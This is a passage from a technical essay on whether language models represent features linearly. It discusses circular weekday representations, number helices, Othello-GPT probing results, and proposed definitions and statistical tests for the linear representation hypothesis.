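Engels and colleagues supply a reason. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the inputs, and call it reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the list splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Or the feature may be a mixture, in which $b$ stays fixed at zero on some share $w$ of the inputs and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere:

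$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b)$$

They give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of independent parts. The breed of a dog is an example of a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

A continuous circle is irreducible. Its coordinates aren't independent, because knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second, and no line contains more than two of its points. It is less clear whether seven exact, equally likely points are irreducible, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the probability. Under a strict reading of the definition, every finite set of points is a mixture.

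In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is the smallest amount of information that $a$ gives about $b$ under any rotation. The second is the largest share of inputs that fall in a narrow band around a line or, in more than two dimensions, a flat slice of the space. With their usual band width, that share is 29 per cent for the seven points on a circle. If each day had its own direction, at right angles to the others, the share would be 86 per cent, because six of the seven days would have a value of zero along any one day's direction.

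They searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild a circle from two vectors, but both would then be active on almost every input, which its training penalizes. It does better by learning many vectors around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring vectors are similar, so grouping an autoencoder's vectors by cosine similarity should put all the circle's vectors in one group.

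In GPT-2 small, this gave 1,000 groups, and they inspected about 500 by eye. Three showed clear circles, for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on the two measures combined. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them, for example because most have more than two dimensions.

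### Arithmetic on the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, which would get 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. The other two models failed when the same kind of problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

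The interventions changed the starting day inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Engels and colleagues took the activation at the day's token, kept the five directions along which it varied most, and fitted two linear probes to find the circle's two coordinates. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the coordinates to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the new day.

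They also repeated the test in Mistral with the plane that the autoencoder had found at layer 8. After the change, the new correct answer scored an average of 2.01 points higher than the old one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. The autoencoder's plane worked better than the circle at other layers. At layer 6, it gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect.

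Shi and colleagues interpret these interventions more narrowly, as showing that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the activation is set to its average, but not that the model relies on the circle when the rest is intact.

The task itself gives a further reason to treat the two coordinates as one feature. Moving forward two days turns a point $(x, y)$ by about 103 degrees, so its new first coordinate is

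$$x' = -0.22\,x - 0.97\,y$$

A network that moves around the circle in this way needs both old coordinates to compute either new one. No single steering vector can represent "the next day", because the steps between days point in different directions. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of only 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the seven steps around the circle add up to zero. The days therefore fail the test of a shared direction that "king" and "queen" pass, although a single rotation matrix moves every day to the next.

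### What the change of title concedes

The paper first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In a footnote to the later version, Engels and colleagues explain that the first version prompted discussion of the difference between non-linear and multidimensional features. They now agree that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

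This gives up the claim that circles count against addition. Their revised superposition hypothesis keeps the sum and changes what goes into it:

$$x = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + \dots$$

Each $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers, and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places the list in its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. A proof shows that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the whole space. The construction in the proof needs a space with about four times as many dimensions if every list doubles in length, though the best arrangement may need far fewer.

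Requiring a feature to lie in a small subspace is weaker than requiring it to add and scale, because any shape drawn in a plane meets the first requirement. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah explains that for a curved feature to scale, moving outward from zero must make it more intense without changing its meaning. Each point on the curve therefore extends to a ray with a fixed meaning, and the meaning can change only when the angle does.

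The circle of days passes the test if its radius represents intensity, and there is some evidence that it does. Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction in their groups that appeared as the circle's radius, making the whole shape resemble a cone, which is a bundle of rays. They also moved Mistral's activation to points between the centre and twice the normal radius, and the results suggested that the model used the angle to determine the day.

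A circle passes this test, but a flat spiral fails, because after one full turn it crosses a ray it has already crossed. A straight line through zero also fails if the feature is a quantity such as latitude, even though latitude along one direction is a standard example of a linear representation. A place at 30 degrees north would have the same activation as one at 60 degrees north represented at half intensity. If the feature is instead "how far north", latitude is its intensity and the problem disappears. Moving the line away from zero also solves the problem, since the points $(1, t)$ all lie on different rays, but this takes two dimensions.

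### Curves, helices and a sphere

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) includes the rays in its definition. A feature is a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year, with distance measured in days. In the activation, length represents how strongly the feature is present and direction represents its value. If nearby values have nearby directions and no two values share a direction, the directions form a curve or surface of the same type as the set of values, so values in a cycle form a loop and values on a timeline form an open curve. Such shapes are called manifolds.

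They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99) but were unevenly spaced. Distances along the curve fitted the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

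Modell and colleagues also plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops bend out of the plane. They suggest that bending is useful because it lets linear probes pick out more sets of points, which the seven days illustrate. On a flat circle, a linear probe with a threshold can pick out only a run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, and not Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because no straight line separates those three from the rest. If the model also stores the cosine and sine of two and three times the angle, the days occupy six dimensions and a linear probe can pick out any set of days.

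Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models as a "generalized helix", made of a straight line and four circles:

$$h(a) = C\left(a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here the list contains one cosine and one sine for each period $T$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The circle with period 10 follows the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. Replacing GPT-J's activation for a number in an addition problem with its helix raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points at the best layer. The full activation raised it by 8.34, a general-purpose approximation of the same size by 6.13, and one built from powers of $a$ by 3.09. But the helix did worse than the general-purpose approximation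 on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. But the formula for the helix is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of $C$, and only the weights are curved functions of the number. Engels's test could also split part of the helix. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, knowing whether a number is odd doesn't help predict its remainder after division by 5, so the circles with periods 2 and 5 are independent. The circle with period 10 is not independent of either.

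A feature may also form a surface, such as a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in models with around 100 billion parameters. In the best cases, predictions for held-out objects explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Using Engels's definition, they describe the result as the first curved irreducible feature of high dimension. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) defines each candidate shape by a distance function, as Modell and colleagues do, and reports that a sphere fits geographic knowledge better than the other shapes tested.

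Researchers disagree about how such curves relate to the hypothesis. Modell and colleagues treat them as an extension of it, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) places them "outside the scope" of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong form. However, their proposed definition allows the value being read to be a list of numbers, so it counts position on a circle as linearly represented.

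The shape also matters for steering, whatever we call it. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre of the circle, with a length of only 0.22, so it hardly represents any day. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that moving along the curve instead smoothly changed how models described colours and temperatures. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites similar work in which steering off the curve could destroy the text's fluency.

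### One curve or many features

Anthropic's update describes a multidimensional feature as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Olah suggests that continuity would make it natural to speak of a single feature, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran nearly this test. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" shifted Monday's activation towards Tuesday, and "very early" shifted it towards Sunday. Their autoencoder had also found a "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

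But separate features that occur together would also produce points in between. If "very late on Monday" activates the Monday and Tuesday features at half strength each, their sum lies halfway between the two in angle. The sum would be about 10 per cent closer to the centre than a point on the circle, but that difference is hard to interpret if radius also represents intensity.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes how separate features could form a circle. Features for neighbouring months often occur together, and a network that compresses twelve such features into few dimensions can arrange them in a ring. The paper distinguishes this from a true feature manifold, such as the circles that small networks use for modular addition, but a picture of the ring alone does not show which of the two it is.

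Texts that mention two days at once could help show whether the days of the week are one feature or seven. On a flat circle, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to about 1.25 times Tuesday's. If the circle held seven separate features, "Monday and Wednesday" would therefore be hard to tell from a strong Tuesday, so a flat circle suits a feature that takes one value at a time. The extra dimensions that Modell and colleagues found reduce this confusion. When the cosines and sines of one, two and three times the angle have equal strength, every pair of days has the same cosine similarity, −1/6, and the angles between the vectors no longer show the order of the week. This arrangement is practically the same as seven separate features. Changing the relative strengths can gradually turn it into the flat circle, with no definite point at which seven features become one.

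Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume the opposite, that activations are sums of one-dimensional "atoms" with strengths of zero or more. They prove that if each activation uses at most $K$ atoms, and texts contain every combination of $K$ atoms in varied enough strengths, the list of atoms is essentially unique. Any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many vectors at once. The proof requires every set of $2K$ atoms to be linearly independent. Seven day vectors in a plane violate this when $K$ is 2 or more, because no three vectors in a plane are linearly independent. The plane's two coordinates don't qualify as atoms either, because they can be negative and nearly always occur together. Peng and colleagues note that features that always occur together can't be separated. So the theorem can't be used to decide whether a flat circle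 is one feature, two or seven.

Their experiments support describing much else in terms of atoms. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 vectors had a close match in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,072 vectors. That would be surprising if most of the directions were arbitrary points on curves. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten vectors on a plain circle, the vectors spread out around it, but no particular set of positions was the natural one. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used an artificial dataset that mixed 64 straight features with 64 curved ones, and the individual autoencoder vectors matched to the features explained only 36 per cent of the variance.

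Both descriptions can also be correct. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text to break the line in time. One can describe the count as a set of discrete features, each active over a range of values, or as a position on a single curve in a space of several dimensions. The paper treats the two descriptions as equivalent here but notes that the discrete one breaks the mechanism into many pieces and interactions, which makes it harder to follow.

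The circle for the days of the week can be called one feature, which makes the rotation easy to describe, or seven features, which makes it easy to check whether a text mentions Monday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their test is purely statistical. In an appendix, they consider a definition based on computation, in which researchers find the smallest subspace whose replacement always changes the answer as it should, then check whether that subspace splits into parts. They didn't adopt it as their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts first, and a subspace that can't be split for calendar arithmetic might split for another task.

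## What counts as a feature, and how to make the claim testable

We can call the circle of weekdays one feature or seven without much harm, since both descriptions fit the same activations. But if anything can count as a feature, every network represents features linearly, and we learn nothing about a network from the claim that it does.

### Why unlimited features make the claim empty

Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text. Take a finite set of texts $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and write $a(t)$ for a network's activation on the text $t$. For each text, define a feature $z_j$ that is 1 if the input is exactly $t_j$ and 0 otherwise, and give it the vector $a(t_j)$. Then

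$$a(t) = z_1(t)\,a(t_1) + z_2(t)\,a(t_2) + \dots + z_N(t)\,a(t_N)$$

holds exactly for every text in the set, because only one term is ever nonzero. The activation is therefore a weighted sum of feature vectors, as the 2022 definition requires. The argument uses no facts about the network, so it works just as well for one with random weights.

You can get the same result for any number of texts with only $d$ features if the first feature is the activation's first entry, the second feature is its second entry, and so on. Linear probes read these features perfectly. Garg and colleagues' definition admits them, even though Garg and colleagues think of features as existing independently of any language model. The definition admits any function of the text, and for a given network each activation entry is such a function.

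So if anything can count as a feature, every network represents some features linearly, but none represents all of them linearly once there are enough texts. For example, four points in a plane can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 16 ways, and a straight line can separate the two labels in at most 14 of them. For 10,000 texts and activations with 4,096 entries, linear probes with a threshold can produce fewer than one in $10^{70}$ of the possible labellings.

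Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that even their own examples of non-linear representations "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". The hypothesis needs some limit on how exotic a feature may be.

### What the limits cost

Elhage and colleagues considered requiring that a feature mean something to people, but saw that this would exclude too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, adds the example of a loop counter in a program. A network might store such a counter along a direction, but it would correspond to nothing in the input or output, and one could understand it only by understanding the procedure it belongs to. There is also no natural way to decide what counts as a single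 human concept. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition allows for features that nobody understands, and it excludes odd mixtures such as "cat plus car" if large networks have neurons for cats and for cars but none for the mixture. Elhage and colleagues call the definition slightly circular and say they aren't overly attached to it. Smith points out that it assumes both that the world has such properties and that a large enough network would give each one its own direction. Those assumptions are close to what the linear representation hypothesis is supposed to establish.

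Sparsity, the requirement that few features be active at once, allows the first construction's features, because exactly one of them is active for each text. It excludes using the activation's entries as features, because nearly all of them are nonzero all the time. A cap on the number of features excludes one feature per text but allows one per entry. We therefore need both limits, although tightening one makes the other harder to meet.

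An example of Smith's shows how. A model represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. One can describe its activations with six vectors, of which two are active at a time (red and triangle), or with nine vectors, of which one is active at a time (red triangle). The list of nine is sparser, so an autoencoder with enough room may learn it. But a list of nine vectors fits any nine activations whatever, while the list of six makes a prediction that could fail:

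$$a(\text{red triangle}) - a(\text{red circle}) = a(\text{blue triangle}) - a(\text{blue circle})$$

The claim that the model represents colour and shape linearly adds four independent equations of this kind to the bare list of activations. Smith notes that in the extreme case an autoencoder could learn one vector for every data point, which would explain nothing.

Requiring features to be sparse can also exclude ones that matter. In a two-player board game, it is always one player's turn, and each player has the turn about half the time, so whose turn it is would not count as a feature.

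Others require a feature to have a causal role in the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions and components of circuits, and that the common element is that one can intervene on them. It attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that the word sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The linear representation hypothesis is about how the two are related, so using one word for both can make it look true by definition. Smith avoids this by calling the directions "atoms".

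The drawback of requiring a causal role is that researchers must understand part of a model's mechanism before they can say which features it has. A feature's role may also change with the context. In small language models, Smith found autoencoder vectors that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but many of them looked more specialised when judged by the texts that activated them most.

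A causal role doesn't always settle which feature a model represents. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a hypothetical network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The formula for gravity divides by the squared distance, which favours the second description. But if another part of the network took the square root to estimate a travel time, distance would have a causal role too.

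### Black and white in Othello

The best-known dispute over whether a representation is linear depended on this sort of choice. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs by placing a new one, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour, so one move can change tiles far away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

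To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of tiles at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of neurons misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, but on the untrained network they barely improved on the linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

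They also adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a board with one tile changed, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network was apparently using a representation that no linear probe could read, so the result looked like a real counterexample. Neel Nanda took it as moderate evidence against linearity. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he reports that Martin Wattenberg, an author on the original paper, also thought the representation was non-linear. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation.

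Nanda then noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One was active when tile D1 was white and E2 was black on odd moves, and when the colours were reversed on even moves. The network plays both sides, so in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", which worked almost perfectly. The table gives their lowest and highest accuracy across layers.

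| Method | Lowest, per cent | Highest, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Guess what is most common on that tile at that move | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear probe for black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, found nearly the same numbers for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent.

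A toy version with one filled tile explains the difference. Let $s$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's, and let $m$ be 1 if the disc on the tile is mine and −1 if it is yours. Suppose that the activation is $(s, m)$. The disc is black exactly when $s$ and $m$ are equal. For any linear probe, $w_1s + w_2m + b$, the readings for the two black cases add up to $2b$, and so do the readings for the two white cases. The probe therefore can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. But a probe with one layer of neurons can compute

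$$\text{ReLU}(s + m) + \text{ReLU}(-s - m)$$

which is 2 for black and 0 for white. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe was doing something like this.

The 75 per cent accuracy of the linear probes for black and white probably had little to do with colour. Averaged over a game, about half the tiles are empty. A probe that always distinguished empty tiles from filled ones, and guessed the colour of the filled ones, would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

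Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. Othello-GPT represents "mine" linearly but, at least over whole games, not "black". The second result did change the conclusion about networks in general. People had taken the failure of the first probes as a sign that the network used a non-linear format, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still describes the 2022 paper as evidence for a non-linear world model. The second result suggested instead that researchers had asked about the wrong feature, and Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

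If researchers may replace a feature whenever a linear probe fails, no failure can count against linearity, because in principle they can always find a replacement, as the features in the first construction show. But "mine" has three advantages over those features. Researchers can define it from the rules of the game without looking at any activations. It applies to positions the probes had never seen, since Nanda and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 new games. And it is the feature the task needs, because a position's legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. It also made the network easier to control. Adding a single vector at each layer to change a tile left 0.10 wrong moves per prediction on average, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 with no intervention.

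### All features or some

Smith distinguishes a weak reading of the linear representation hypothesis, that directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong reading, that they represent all or the vast majority of them. Smith separates both from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. A network could store everything along directions and still be mostly incomprehensible.

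Lee and colleagues cite the onion representation, the circles and the number helix as evidence against the strong claim, along with a spiral that other researchers found for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. How much these cases count against it depends on the choice of features, as it did in Othello. Smith's claim is also only about the vast majority of features, so a few counterexamples can't refute it unless someone knows roughly how many features there are.

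Smith's main argument, which doesn't depend on curves, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. AlphaZero, a chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through long sequences of possible play. If it prefers one move to another because of what happened in that search, the preference is real, but the reason may not be stored anywhere inside the program. Similarly, a network may move a knight correctly because of many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. Finding more directions by probing can't refute this possibility, because the claim is that some of what a network knows isn't represented by any direction.

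The argument challenges a different claim than the counterexamples do. If a network never represents the knight's rule, then the rule isn't a feature it represents non-linearly. A defender of the strong claim could accept the example and restrict the claim to what the network represents explicitly. The restricted claim might be true, but a complete list of directions would no longer be a complete description of the network.

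In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thinks one objection was probably always enough to refute the version in which every direction has a simple meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith also thinks the strong view was once very common among interpretability researchers, though few ever stated it, and is much less common now.

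The weak claim has the opposite problem, because a single good example proves it if "some" means at least one, and nobody has said how many examples it would take if "some" means "many". The essay called the claim well supported by evidence, which some readers doubted. Smith replied that one can often find uncontroversial examples of directions that represent something, but conceded that it is a bit of a leap from there to the claim as worded in the essay.

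No experiment can count against the weak claim, either. When a feature turns out not to have a direction, a defender can answer that the claim covers only some features. Lee and colleagues add that support for one feature is not support for another, even when both have the same name. Park, Choe and Veitch studied gender with pairs such as "king" and "queen", while Anthropic studied gender bias in Claude 3 Sonnet with sentences about a nurse, so a result about one doesn't settle the other. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested, and earlier results may not hold for them.

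### A definition that fixes the details

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a wider demand that interpretability researchers make claims others can falsify and reproduce. Lee and colleagues propose to meet it by replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. Their September 2026 definition requires a researcher to choose six things in advance, which are shown below with possible choices for Othello.

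| Symbol | What it stands for | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | The model | Othello-GPT, trained on random games |
| $l$ | The location in the model | The residual stream after a particular layer |
| $y$ | The feature, with its possible values | Tile E6 is mine, yours or empty |
| $D$ | The evaluation distribution | Positions from random legal games |
| $\ell$ | The loss, a penalty for wrong readings | 1 if the highest of three scores belongs to a wrong answer, otherwise 0 |
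| $\varepsilon$ | The tolerance | 0.05 |

Model $M$ linearly represents the feature at $l$ over $D$ if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W a(t) + b,\; y(t)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $a(t)$ is now the activation of $M$ at $l$. In words, some linear probe with a constant must have an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on texts drawn from $D$. (A separate condition covers whether the model uses what the probe reads.)

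With the choices in the table, and averaging over tiles, "mine, yours or empty" passes easily at the best layer, with a probe error of 0.4 per cent. "Black, white or empty" fails, with an error of 25 per cent. The two findings no longer seem to conflict, because they concern different choices of $y$.

Changing $D$ can reverse the answer too. Nanda found that a linear probe for black and white is nearly perfect when fitted and tested on only one player's moves. In the toy version, $s$ is then always 1, so "black" and "mine" mean the same thing. The same probe works reasonably well on the other player's moves if one swaps its answers. So Othello-GPT linearly represents "black" over positions where it is black's turn, and over positions where it is white's turn, but not over both together.

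The tolerance matters as much. "Black, white or empty" passes at most layers with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but it would pass in any network with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This is because always answering "empty" is wrong only 47 per cent of the time, as Li and colleagues note, and a probe with $W = 0$ can give that answer whatever the activation is.

Because the definition averages the error, it works poorly for rare features. Suppose one text in 100,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A probe that always answers "no" has an average error of 0.001 per cent, so every network would linearly represent the bridge at any reasonable tolerance. You can avoid this by choosing a $D$ in which half the texts mention the bridge, or by requiring the probe to do much better than the best constant answer, but the definition requires neither. Garg and colleagues' linear accessibility doesn't have this problem, because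 it requires a small error on every text in the set. It is also much harder to satisfy, since a large error on one unusual text is enough to violate it.

Averages can mislead for common features too. If each of the 64 readings of a board had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole board would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. Whether Othello-GPT "linearly represents the board" would then depend on whether the loss counts wrong tiles or wrong boards. The errors aren't actually independent. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes became less accurate late in the game, so a $D$ made up of endgames would also give a worse result.

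The definition also doesn't prevent the claim from being empty, the problem this section began with, because $y$ can still be any function. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow $y$ to be the strength that a sparse autoencoder assigns to one of its vectors. The usual encoder is almost a linear probe, so a linear probe will almost certainly recover whether the vector is active. A test is informative only when the researcher specifies the feature in some other way, as one can specify "mine" from the rules of Othello.

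$D$ also needs to be a distribution, not just the texts at hand. An activation in Othello-GPT has 512 entries, so a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labels exactly on 513 positions, even labels assigned by coin toss, provided the positions' activations have no special alignment. Nanda and colleagues fitted their probes on 3.5 million games, and the probes' accuracy on new games supports the claim.

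### Common facts and rare ones

GloVe scored 75 per cent on one set of word analogies and under 30 per cent on another, so whether it appears to represent relations between words as steps in a shared direction depends on which set is used. This is a reason to state $D$. The two sets contain different relations, and each score is an average over many features, so reporting each relation separately would have been more useful than either score.

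Work by Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025), which Lee and colleagues describe, goes some way towards explaining such differences. It concerns relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. Here a relation is linear if one matrix and one constant vector turn the subject's activation at a middle layer into the object's activation at the last layer:

$$a_{\text{object}} = W a_{\text{subject}} + b$$

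The same $W$ and $b$ must work for every pair, so the map that takes France to Paris must also take Japan to Tokyo. This requirement is looser than requiring a fixed vector, which is the special case where $W$ leaves the subject's activation unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that such a map works well for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well.

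In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found that relations tend to be linear in this sense only when their subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. A researcher who tests a model on famous facts may therefore conclude that it represents relations linearly, while one who tests it on obscure facts may conclude the opposite. Two models with the same design could also differ because they were trained on different data. The definition of Lee and colleagues correctly treats them as two different models $M$, but it doesn't identify training data as the reason they differ.

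The finding is a correlation. Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequent co-occurrence causes linear structure and whether it is the only factor.

### Beating chance is not enough

Some researchers have turned the hypothesis into a statistical test. They choose a null hypothesis, which describes how the activations would look without linear structure, and check whether the data are too unlikely under it. Lee and colleagues describe three examples:

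- Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they do after one shuffles the attributes among the embeddings. They do.
- Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes on two image classifiers can predict attributes such as an object's size or position better than chance. They can.
- Yuxiao Li and colleagues (2025) rejected the hypothesis that the vectors they studied follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a featureless cloud of points.

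Lee and colleagues object that rejecting this kind of null hypothesis does not establish linear representation. The vectors can differ from a Gaussian cloud in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with features lying along directions. Some tests also depend on assumptions about how features are distributed that are hard to justify outside the original dataset.

Tests against chance or shuffled labels can also be too easy to pass, as Othello shows. The linear probes for black, white and empty were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for guessing the most common answer for each tile at each move. Over thousands of positions, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. The representation would therefore have passed such a test as linear, although researchers took this case as evidence against linearity. The untrained network might have passed too,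 since its probes were right more than 70 per cent of the time.

The circle of weekdays is another example. No direction puts all seven days in order, yet the best linear probe for the day's number explains 66 per cent of its variance. With enough sentences about each day, the probe would almost certainly pass a test against shuffled labels.

These tests show that a linear probe can recover something about a feature, but the hypothesis is that it can recover nearly everything. A better null hypothesis would be that the probe's error is larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a probe makes 10 errors on 1,000 new and independent texts, we can confidently reject an error rate of 5 per cent. For black and white discs, the same test would fail to reject, as it should. Reporting how well a non-linear probe does would also help. In Othello, the gap between 75 per cent for the linear probe and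 98.7 per cent for the non-linear one showed that the linear probe was missing something, which prompted the search for a better feature.

### What local claims leave out

A claim about one model, layer, feature and distribution can be true or false, but a collection of such claims is not a theory. The general hypothesis was vague, but unlike a list of past results, it could guide research. Olah predicted that Othello-GPT had an underlying linear representation before anyone had found one in that network. Knowing which features were linear in other models would have implied nothing about Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues count the successful prediction as evidence that the hypothesis has "real predictive power".

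One success is modest evidence, though, and the prediction was harder to disprove than it looks. It didn't name the feature, so if linear probes for "mine" and "yours" had failed, Olah could still have expected a probe for some other feature to work. To be testable, the prediction needed to limit the candidate features, for example to those that can be defined in a few words from the rules of the game.

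We can also see patterns across models and layers only by comparing local claims. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems about linear structure concern the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and they know of no explanation for this. A definition that treats each layer separately is equally compatible with this pattern and any other.

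A list of features can't be complete, either. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Olah describes an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a version of Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about individual street corners and small coffee shops there, but the autoencoder had no features for them. Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred times more features to find, and said many might be too rare for current methods to find. If so, almost every local claim about such a model will remain untested.

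Some claims fall between the two extremes. Merullo and colleagues' finding is one, because it covers relations that nobody has tested yet and could be wrong about them. A researcher could take a new relation, count how often its pairs occur together in the training data, and use that count to predict whether a linear map will fit before trying one.

Random sampling would support another kind of general claim. If researchers drew 100 features at random from a stated collection and found that the model represented all of them linearly, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it represents at least 97 per cent of the collection linearly. The features tested so far are nothing like a random sample, because researchers choose features that are easy to describe and label. The collection might contain every relation in a large database of facts, but this would exclude loop counters and any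 features that people have no words for.

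## Information that is present versus information that is used

A linear probe can show that Othello-GPT's activations contain information about who owns each disc, but not that the network uses this information to predict moves. Lee and colleagues therefore include a separate condition that the network must use the feature. A feature can fail this condition even when a probe reads it perfectly.

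Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and one layer's activation is $(g, n)$, where $g$ is 1 for a female subject and −1 for a male one, and $n$ is 0.5 for a plural subject and −0.5 for a singular one. Later layers produce "are" when $n$ is positive, and multiply $g$ by zero. The probe $(1, 0)$ reads gender without error, but deleting $g$ would never change the model's prediction.

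### Three checks on a probe

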